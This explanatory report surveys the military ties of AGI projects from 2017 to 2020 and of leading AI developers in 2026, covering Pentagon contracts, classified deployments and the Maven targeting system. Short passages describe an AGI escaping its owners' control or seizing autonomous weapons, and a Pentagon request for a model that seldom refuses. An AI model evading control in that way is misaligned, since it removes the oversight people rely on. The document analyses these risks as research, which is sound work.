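# Military connections of artificial general intelligence projects, and why risk research on defence is scarce

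## What are AGI projects, autonomous weapons and defence risk research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Some of the groups trying to build it have ties to armed forces. A 2021 systematic review found no peer-reviewed study of the risks of AGI in defence, and nobody has established why.

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review, meaning a literature review that fixes its search terms and inclusion rules in advance and reports every exclusion. It suggested that defence research on AGI may be confidential or may not deal with risk, but it did not test either suggestion. Testing them first requires defining "AGI", "autonomous weapon" and "military connection", which are all looser terms than they look.

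### Artificial general intelligence

Most AI is narrow, meaning it works only within one field or one set of tasks. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue might also have beaten him at multiplication, but not at other tasks. McLean and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no AGI yet existed, so any example from that time has to be hypothetical. A single AGI system might play the chess match, then draft a contract, then learn to run a warehouse it has never seen.

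AGI has no agreed definition. Some researchers define general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which sets no minimum level of skill. Fitzgerald and colleagues similarly say that an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated, although people usually presume that an AGI would be very capable. McLean and colleagues set a higher threshold, using "AGI" for non-human agents with intelligence at or above the human level. A clumsy but versatile system could therefore be AGI by one definition and not by another. The terms "strong AI" and "artificial superintelligence" also appear in the articles in the 2021 review. "Artificial superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

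An AGI project is a group that says it is building AGI, or that does research and development towards it. This category also has unclear boundaries, and Fitzgerald and colleagues adopted the phrase "fuzzy set" for the AGI community and warned that other researchers might interpret the same evidence differently. They excluded groups working only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Their list still ranged from one-person projects on a code-sharing site to OpenAI and DeepMind, which are also frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

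### Autonomous weapons

A widely used official definition, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department uses "select" to mean identifying a particular object or group for attack. (The Trump administration has since rebranded the department as the Department of War.)

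The definition covers weapons and does not mention AI, so it can include a weapon that follows fixed rules written decades ago but excludes an AGI with no access to weapons. Mines, which also go off without an operator's decision, fall outside the directive only because its drafters excluded them by name.

A weapon can be autonomous in this sense even if a person supervises it. The department uses the label "operator-supervised" for autonomous weapons that pick their own targets but let an operator break off the engagement. The standard case is defending a ship or base against a wave of incoming missiles, which may come too fast for a person to approve each shot.

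The department calls a remotely piloted drone a remotely operated platform, meaning a craft under the active control of an operator who is not on board. If that operator chooses the target and fires, the drone is no more autonomous than a crewed aircraft. But a drone can also carry software that picks targets by itself, so the lack of a crew does not show whether it is autonomous.

Some software only recommends targets. It may find, identify and rank objects in a video feed, but a person decides which to attack. The department classes a weapon with such functions as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator chooses the individual targets or specific groups of targets. A specific group is, for example, one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. An operator who sends a munition against a column of tanks that he has chosen is therefore using a semi-autonomous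 weapon. If he sends it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous because the munition selects its own targets.

This line is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the software that links the steps would fall within the definition, whoever fires the weapon. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that there was no internationally agreed definition, and that the international debate had relied heavily on the American wording of 2012. The 2012 text referred to a "human operator" and the 2023 text refers only to an "operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it appears.

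The disagreement continued in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the American definitions without replacing them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that month, raising concerns about rapidly revising what he called the core Pentagon policy document on the subject. Any definition quoted from the directive now needs a date, and those above are from January 2023.

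### Degrees of military connection

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as having a military connection if it was based in a military organisation, received military funding or collaborated with a military in some other way, "however limited". Military grants for basic research with no application in view counted, as did military work unrelated to the project's AGI.

The surveys had no scale for how close a connection came to the use of force. A rough scale would run from funding for basic research, through general office software, intelligence analysis and targeting support, to control of a weapon.

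Funding for basic research is the military connection furthest from combat. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a cluster of university projects whose stated aim was to advance knowledge, many of which had funding from military research agencies such as the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Such an agency can fund work on AGI without any clear idea of how its armed forces would use the result.

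General office software covers tools that a bank or hospital might also buy, such as coding assistants. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 let developers use AI to write code but treat the output as unverified. A person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. This rung is not wholly harmless, because an assistant's code can end up in software that is important in combat.

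When analysts use AI for intelligence work, such as summarising intercepted messages, it starts to shape what commanders believe about an enemy. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the June memorandum directs American agencies to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting missions and to widen access to frontier models. The memorandum is evidence of policy, but it does not establish what any particular model is doing.

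Targeting support means helping people decide what to strike. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used AI from Anthropic, a frontier developer, in finding and destroying almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. This secondhand account does not make clear how much of the work the AI did. The Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg story. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person initiates each action. But the same story describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Such a system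 would be at or near the top of the ladder, depending on which actions the AI may start.

The highest level is control of a weapon, where the software itself selects and engages targets. The ship defences described above are a long-standing example and do not need anything close to AGI. A newer example is still planned. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that US Army guidance of 1 October calls for the faster fielding of "autonomous fires" (autonomous artillery, rockets and missiles) by fiscal year 2028.

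A count that treats every level of military connection equally reveals little about weapons. A university laboratory with a DARPA grant and a company whose model ranks targets for an air campaign each add one to the total. The total can rise because more laboratories win grants, yet stay the same when a company that already sells office software to the military starts working on targeting. Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately chose a broad rule because few projects had any connection, which they thought made a broad rule more informative. They also reported that the connections in their nine cases were mostly to basic research and sometimes to tactical uses, which is more useful than the count to anyone interested in weapons.

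General-purpose systems are also easier than narrow ones to move from routine work to military or intelligence work. Deep Blue, which was built to play chess, could not have done intelligence work. A large language model, the kind of AI model trained on text behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can summarise both a budget and an intercepted call. Moving it from one task to the other may take new permissions and data more than new research, so a survey that looks only at research projects could easily miss the change.

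### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Military AI can cause harm through accidents, misuse or loss of control, and the remedies differ. Suppose a warship carries an automatic air-defence system. If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile and shoots it down, that is an accident. If the captain knowingly orders the system to shoot down the airliner, that is misuse. If the system keeps firing and the crew can neither redirect it nor switch it off, they have lost control.

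The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. It can result from a "failure", which the department defines broadly enough to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. The department's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, not to reach the lowest possible risk, which would require weapons never to fire.

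Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the possibility that whoever controls an AGI might use it maliciously to seek power. Such misuse does not require a malfunction, so making the system more reliable and obedient would not protect against it, and may make it worse.

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. McLean and colleagues have a risk category for an AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers, which includes both containment failures during development and loss of control afterwards. When they discuss defence, they worry about losing control of autonomous weapons *to* an AGI. That AGI need not have been part of the weapon, and might have begun with a much weaker military connection or none at all.

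These categories overlap. When an enemy hacks a weapon, a person is still directing it, but its owners have clearly lost control under the definition above. The Department of Defense lists cyber-attack among the causes of failure, alongside ordinary malfunctions. An accident can also become a loss of control if the fault that caused it disables the off switch.

### Research on capability and research on risk

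Capability research makes a system do more or do the same thing better. Risk research is the study of what could go wrong with the system, how likely that is and what would prevent it. For example, a paper on a faster way to recognise tanks in drone footage is capability research, while a study of how often the method mistakes a bus for a tank, and what the operators do next, is risk research.

McLean and colleagues applied this distinction in their review, accepting articles about the risks of AGI and rejecting those concerned only with its algorithms, engineering, architecture or programming. One accepted article, by Barrett and Baum, models how a self-improving AI might cause a catastrophe. As Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, including that people fail to contain the AI, that they fail to make its goals safe and that nothing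 deters it from pursuing them. The model shows where people could intervene, but it would not help anyone build such an AI.

Some work both studies risk and helps improve weapons. The Department of Defense wants tests of autonomous weapons to include analysis of unanticipated behaviour, which is a form of risk research. Engineers can use the same tests to make the weapons perform better.

Defence risk research is *published* study of what could go wrong when AI is built for, or used by, armed forces. As McLean and colleagues suggested, work can fall outside this definition because it is unpublished, like a thorough test report that never leaves the Pentagon, or because it does not address risk, as may be true of an open paper on target recognition. Their review was narrower than the definition, since it admitted only articles in peer-reviewed journals. It excluded conference papers, books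 and grey literature (reports, theses and working papers published outside such journals). The 2020 survey of AGI projects, a technical report, would not have been eligible.

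## How many AGI projects had military connections in 2017 and 2020?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to humanity as a whole, published both surveys of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 active projects. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey with a wider search and listed 72. Nine of the 72 had an identifiable military connection, two had none, and the researchers could not tell for the other 61.

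### The worry about a race

Interest in the military connections of AGI projects goes back to a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, Shulman worried that nations would compete to build AGI for economic and military dominance, and that this competition could destabilise international relations. If he was right, armed forces should eventually fund AGI work or do it themselves, and public records might show some of that activity.

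A race could also make AGI less safe, because a team that takes time over safety may lose to one that does not. In a 2016 model of such a race by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger grows with the number of projects and with how strongly each team prefers its own AGI to a rival's. It also grows when the teams are closely matched, because skimping on safety then gives a team a greater advantage. Rival armed forces would presumably want very strongly to win. It was less clear whether military development of AGI would be worse than the alternatives. In 2011 Baum and others asked AGI experts to compare development by corporations, open-source communities and the US military, and the experts disagreed, especially about the last two.

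### How the researchers found and classified projects

According to GCRI's web summary of the 2017 paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, the sources for the first survey included 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020.

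A project counted as active in 2020 if it had made any visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. For 2017, the update had to fall between 2015 and 2017. It did not have to show progress towards AGI, since a project might keep that work private. Projects that closed during the period still counted, so the 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber shut down during the COVID-19 pandemic.

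To look for military connections, the researchers ran keyword searches on project websites and the wider web. They also read the acknowledgements in recent papers, where academics usually name their funders. They then gave each project one of three codes:

- **Yes:** the project had at least one identifiable military connection.
- **No:** the project stated that it did not collaborate with militaries.
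- **Unspecified:** the researchers could not reach a definite judgement.

This made it much easier to classify a project as "yes" than as "no". A single grant in an acknowledgements section was enough for a "yes", but a project remained "unspecified" if a long search found nothing. The 2017 survey had also allowed a "no" when researchers could check an entire project for connections. Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped that option because they considered it too difficult, so two Swedish projects, Animats and Alice in Wonderland, moved from "no" to "unspecified" although the projects themselves had not changed.

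Only two projects were classed as having no military connections in both 2017 and 2020. One was AERA at Reykjavik University, whose leader, Kristinn Thórisson, had criticised military AI in the ethics policy of a partner institute. The other was the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience consortium whose EU funding restricted it to civil purposes.

### What nine out of 72 can show

Nine of the 72 projects on the list had known military connections, and another 61 were unspecified. Based on these data alone, the share with military connections could be anywhere from 12.5%, if none of the 61 had one, to 97% (70 of 72), if all of them did.

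The true figure was probably much nearer the bottom of this range. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that many of the 61 had no military connection, because these projects did not work on military applications and were not at institutions that tend to have such connections, such as US universities. This is a reasonable judgement about small software companies, but if only six of the 61 had an undiscovered connection, the share would rise from 12.5% to 21%.

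The coding rules made a "no" much harder to assign than a "yes". Leaving out the unknown cases and dividing nine by the 11 projects with a definite answer gives 82%, which therefore overstates the share of projects with military connections.

The 12.5% is a minimum only for the 72 listed projects. The share among all AGI projects would be lower if the researchers missed projects without military connections, though the count of nine could only rise.

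### Why the share fell between 2017 and 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues went back to 2017 as well. They recoded the original 45 projects under their new rules, and then added 25 more that had been active in 2017 but were missing from the first survey. This gives three sets of figures:

| Set of projects | Total | Yes | No | Unspecified | Known share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
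| Active in 2017, original list | 45 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 22% | 96% |
| Active in 2017, enlarged list | 70 | 10 | 2 | 58 | 14% | 97% |
| Active in 2020 | 72 | 9 | 2 | 61 | 12.5% | 97% |

The share of projects with known military connections fell from 22% in the 2017 survey to 12.5% in the 2020 survey, a drop of almost ten percentage points. About eight of those points come from adding 25 projects to the 2017 list. Of the added projects, 21 were at private companies and 24 were in the two smallest size classes, with roughly 15 staff or fewer. None had a known military connection, so adding them lowered the share. Actual change between 2017 and 2020 accounts for less than two points.

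Another way to remove the effect of the wider search is to count only the projects that the old methods would have found in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues say those methods would have found only 13 of their 39 new projects. Adding the 33 projects still active from the original list gives 46. Nine projects with military connections out of 46 is 20%, compared with 22% in 2017.

Of the 33 projects that survived from 2017 to 2020, seven had a known military connection in 2017 and nine had one in 2020. The two additions were the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three other projects with military connections, DSO-CA, Icarus and SNePS, dropped off the list because they had become inactive. The surveys record no project that gave up its military connection while continuing its AGI work.

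In their summary, Fitzgerald and colleagues list "a decrease in projects with military connections" among the trends of the period, but note that all such changes were small compared with the differences between the two surveys. The number of projects fell only from ten to nine, which is not evidence that AGI developers were moving away from armed forces.

Ten is the better figure for 2017, although McLean and colleagues, citing the 2017 survey, give nine of 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues say ten but name only nine projects: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The missing project appears to be Cyc, a system run by the Texas company Cycorp. The 2020 entry for Cyc lists military connections and notes no change to them since 2017, although it does note changes to Cyc's goals and its engagement on safety. One of the sources for Cyc's military work dates from 2005.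 The totals also work only if Cyc is included, since ten projects, minus the three that became inactive, plus the two Chinese ones, makes nine. The difference between nine and ten projects in 2017 is only the difference between 20% and 22%.

### What the connections were

The nine projects with known military connections in 2020 were as follows.

| Project | Home | Known military connection |
|---|---|---|
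| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | Funding from the US Office of Naval Research; US Army, Navy and Air Force bodies among its listed collaborators |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | Navy funding for an earlier system, IDA, which the Navy also used |
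| Sigma | University of Southern California | Army, Navy and Air Force research funding |
| Soar | University of Michigan and the company SoarTech | SoarTech's customers include Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories and DARPA |
| Cyc | Cycorp | A $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
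| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A paper written with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |

The six university projects all worked on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the overall structure of a mind. ACT-R, for example, is both a theory of human thinking and a framework for simulating it, while Leabra models the activity of nerve cells. Most of the projects' military connections were research grants. LIDA's had a practical but mundane side, since the Navy used IDA for "job distribution".

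Most of the known military connections were at US universities, which had only eight of the 72 projects. Six of those eight had a connection, and the exceptions, NARS and ANSNA, were both at Temple University. Two of the five projects based in China also had one, and Cyc was the only known case among the remaining 59. The overall share of 12.5% therefore combines US academic projects, where military money was normal, with all other projects, where it was rare or not visible.

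Some of this contrast may come from the method. Academic papers routinely name their funders, and the researchers read those acknowledgements. Private companies do not routinely name their defence customers, and may have commercial or contractual reasons not to. A search of public sources is therefore likely to find a larger share of the military connections at universities than at companies.

Cyc and Soar went beyond basic research. Doug Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 to combine a large store of common-sense knowledge with software that reasons about it, and Cycorp sold consulting services based on it to companies and governments. The work under its terrorism contract was a form of intelligence analysis. Soar dates from 1981, and its spin-off SoarTech advertised military applications heavily on its website. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged these uses largely tactical, meaning they would improve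 existing military capacity bit by bit. They do not describe any of the nine projects as controlling a weapon.

The evidence for the two Chinese projects is weaker. The only evidence for the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence is one co-written paper from 2018. The China Brain Project listed the military academy as a partner, alongside Peking and Tsinghua universities, but the project aimed partly to reduce the burden of brain disorders, so a military medical academy could have been interested for purely medical reasons. However, the project's leader, Mu-Ming Poo, also described learning from the brain as a way to build "stronger and more general machine intelligence".

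The project closest to an armed force was DSO-CA, which appears only in the 2017 figures. It was based at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency, and modelled how the human brain processes information. It became inactive when its leader, Gee Wah Ng, left. After that, no known AGI project was based in a military or defence organisation.

All nine projects were also fairly small. Fitzgerald and colleagues put none of them above their medium class of roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff. The four largest projects, Blue Brain (a Swiss brain-simulation project), the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI, had no known military connection.

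### Was any military pursuing AGI for strategic purposes?

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They meant purposes on the scale that worried Shulman, such as dominating other states, rather than improving tools for existing tasks. They also found no large government AGI project of any kind. They mention high-level interest in AI, such as China's national AI plan and Vladimir Putin's remark that AI was "the future", but these appeared to be about narrow AI.

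The researchers also used the projects' stated goals as evidence. Eight of the nine projects with military connections said they wanted to advance knowledge, and the other, Cyc, said it wanted to benefit people. No project on the list gave military advantage as a goal. The researchers inferred that the projects and their host institutions were setting the goals, rather than the militaries that funded them. This is plausible for university laboratories, but the evidence is weak because it consists of what the projects chose to publish. A military may also have its own reasons for funding a project that only aims to advance knowledge.

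The larger difficulty is that a military with a serious interest in AGI would probably classify the work. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this and treat secret programmes as beyond the scope of their survey. A search of websites and journals would probably miss such a programme, so finding none is only slight evidence that none exists. It is stronger evidence against a large open programme with a billion-dollar budget like the Human Brain Project's, which would have been hard to miss.

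In the body of the report, the researchers limit their conclusion to the publicly available record, but in the executive summary they say that the absence of large government projects suggests that no government was "aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage". Their method can support only the narrower conclusion.

They also mention work that might be a step towards AGI without using the name. Two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, dealt with autonomous systems and neuromorphic computing, which means hardware or software modelled on nerve cells. DARPA also helped to fund C-BRIC, a $27 million centre for brain-inspired computing that involved ten US universities, and supported the development of TrueNorth, a brain-inspired IBM chip. The researchers excluded C-BRIC from the survey because it did not explicitly aim at AGI, and the IBM project because it was about hardware. These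 exclusions follow from their definition of an AGI project, but they mean that the nine cases do not cover all military spending on research relevant to AGI.

### What the searches could have missed

The surveys relied on published information. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English and found just five projects based in China and three in Russia. They could easily have missed projects that published mainly in Chinese or Russian, and military connections in those two countries would be among the most important to anyone worried about a race.

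The 2020 survey identified six projects that were already active in 2017 but did not have a website until later, some perhaps because they were working in private before a launch. On that basis, the researchers estimated that about six more projects might have been active without a public presence in 2020. This method can only detect projects that eventually go public, so it cannot show how many never do, a group that would include any classified military projects.

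The exclusion of most deep-learning groups is a more serious limit for readers today. The researchers left out Google Brain, for instance, because they judged it not focused enough on AGI, even though it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. They also looked at seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI project at any of them. They excluded most deep learning because there was too much of it to survey project by project and experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. They warned that if it could, the picture would look substantially different. Large language models are deep-learning systems, so the exclusion removed much of the field that later produced the most capable general-purpose AI.

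The list marked military connections as "unspecified" for both OpenAI and DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that Google, DeepMind's owner, had extensive US defence contracts, which appeared unrelated to DeepMind. DeepMind researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but DeepMind was still not marked "no", and the pledge would still have allowed many other kinds of military work.

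The survey's decision not to count Google's military contracts as a connection for DeepMind is open to question. It names Google as DeepMind's lead institution, and it counted the military customers of SoarTech, a joint lead institution of Soar, as a connection for Soar. The different treatment may be justified because SoarTech grew out of Soar, while Google did not grow out of DeepMind. However, the survey's rule was meant to include military connections unrelated to a project's AGI work. The same problem arises with Uber AI Labs, which was listed as "unspecified" even though Uber had a partnership with the US Army Research Lab on flying taxis. Counting the two parent companies' connections would raise the total from nine to 11, or 15% of the list, and would put one of the four largest AGI projects among those with military connections.

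## Which AGI developers work with militaries in 2026?

Eight of 13 leading AI developers have an identifiable military connection in 2026. They are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and the French company Mistral. The other five are Chinese, and most of the public evidence about them consists of American allegations.

These figures are this report's own tally, not a published survey. The tally follows the 2020 survey's rule for classifying developers as "yes", "no" or "unspecified", and no developer on the list is classified as "no".

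The 13 companies are a hand-picked group of large developers, unlike the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, so the tally cannot show how much the overall share has risen. A fairer comparison tracks the developers on both lists. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were classified as "unspecified" in 2020 and are "yes" now.

### How company policies changed

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used AI to find objects in drone video. After staff protests in 2018, it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI dropped that wording in 2024 and Google reversed its ban in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Meta also opened its Llama models to American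 defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

These changes came before most of the military work. In late 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the Pentagon was using generative AI mostly in small projects and tests, and much of its AI work consisted of routine tasks that any office would automate.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support.

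A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the four contracts could bring in up to $800 million in total but might bring in much less. Each ceiling is still eight times the size of Cycorp's $25 million terrorism contract, the largest sum given for any of the nine military connections in the 2020 survey.

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out large parts of the documents. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

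All four contracts also provide for an exchange of information:

- The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise it on its AI strategy and brief it on how their future models are likely to perform.
- The Pentagon can give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- Engineers and policy experts from the companies take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations, with military staff.
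- The two sides refine the models together for purposes that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. These terms describe a closer relationship than a software sale, and a much closer one than a research grant. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her claim of close cooperation better than her claim about the systems, because they show what the companies promised to deliver, including models refined for "autonomous systems", but not what anyone built.

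The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that this lets companies help judge their own products. She would prefer independent assessment, and she thinks the forecasts AI companies have published so far offer little evidence.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse military requests. OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the document was an earlier draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. The document is good evidence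 that the Pentagon wanted this language, but it does not establish that OpenAI agreed to it.

### The spread onto classified networks

The next step was to move the models onto classified networks, where the military plans and runs its operations. Anthropic's Claude models were among the few available there early on, largely through software from the data company Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that relying on one model had been a mistake.

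The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over the company's demand for limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors. OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified use on 27 February. An amendment of that date, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

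On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists them as Google, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had by then taken over xAI), OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) confirms the number. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, but a Pentagon official said that some had not yet signed formal contracts.

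The change was less sudden than the announcement made it look. OpenAI said the announcement referred to its existing agreement. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified military settings for years, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) said it was unclear whether the new agreements changed that work much. Both companies sell the cloud computing on which other developers' models run, so a military tie to either company does not necessarily mean that the military uses a model that company trained.

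The Pentagon also uses the models for ordinary office work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told Congress in May that the platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). These figures may overstate how much people do with it. In September an unnamed official said that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil, and that with Claude at home he finished in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) quotes him and a colleague who uses the platform whenever possible.

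### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented route by which general-purpose models have come close to the use of force. It grew out of Project Maven, whose original software scanned drone video and alerted an analyst when something of interest appeared. The current system runs on Palantir software and combines video, intercepted signals, maps and other data so that commanders and operators can work from the same information. Stanley said it had more than 50,000 users, from deployed units up to the president.

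Maven began with narrow AI tasks such as recognising vehicles in video, and much of it still doesn't use language models. But when CDAO announced the July 2025 awards, it also said that it was providing generative models inside Maven. A language model there might summarise reports about a site, answer an analyst's questions or help draw up a list of targets. Some of these tasks contribute much more directly to a strike than others, and the public record seldom shows which of them a model did.

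In his May statement, Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks in the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. He did not say how much of the work the AI did, or the language models in particular, so the figure does not show how many targets AI chose. He was also asking Congress to support large investments in his programmes. He said targeting timelines had gone from "days into seconds", and synchronising targeting across the region had gone from "weeks to hours". These may refer to different stages of the process, but he did not explain.

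The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude models for purposes including "target identification", even though the Pentagon had banned them. The Intercept repeats this report, which is consistent with the Washington Post's account of the first day of the war. TechSpot adds that the military used Claude in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. These claims rest on press reports rather than official documents.

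Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that, by The Intercept's account, killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day. In March 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, questioned whether the Pentagon had enough access to companies' proprietary systems to monitor how they perform.

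By September the Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude. Michael told reporters that this move had finished months earlier, and that about 90% of all classified work had moved. He said Maven's users had tried ChatGPT and liked it "a lot better", and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. His ranking deserves little weight because it comes from one side of a lawsuit, but his remarks show that OpenAI's and xAI's models were by then in use inside the military's main targeting system.

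### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral works with the French military. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models, though the announcement does not show whether the models play any part in targeting. Mistral has also partnered since February 2025 with Helsing, a German company that makes military software and drones.

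The Chinese developers are harder to classify. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying its AI research helped modernise China's armed forces. The same month the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of "Chinese military companies". Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis, and Tencent called its listing a mistake. A company can meet the legal test for the Pentagon's list by contributing to China's defence industry, even if it sells nothing to China's army.

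The claims about DeepSeek and Alibaba are second-hand. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed State Department official saying that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba denied. American officials may have good intelligence, but they also have reasons to portray Chinese competitors as a threat, and they have not published conclusive evidence.

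Whether Baidu has a military connection depends on what counts as one. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military university had tested their AI system with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie. Baidu said it had no affiliation with the researchers. A developer does not become a military partner just because military researchers use a product that is available to anyone. If it did, the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic would also count as partners of the Chinese military, since the trade publication C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used their models to train defence systems.

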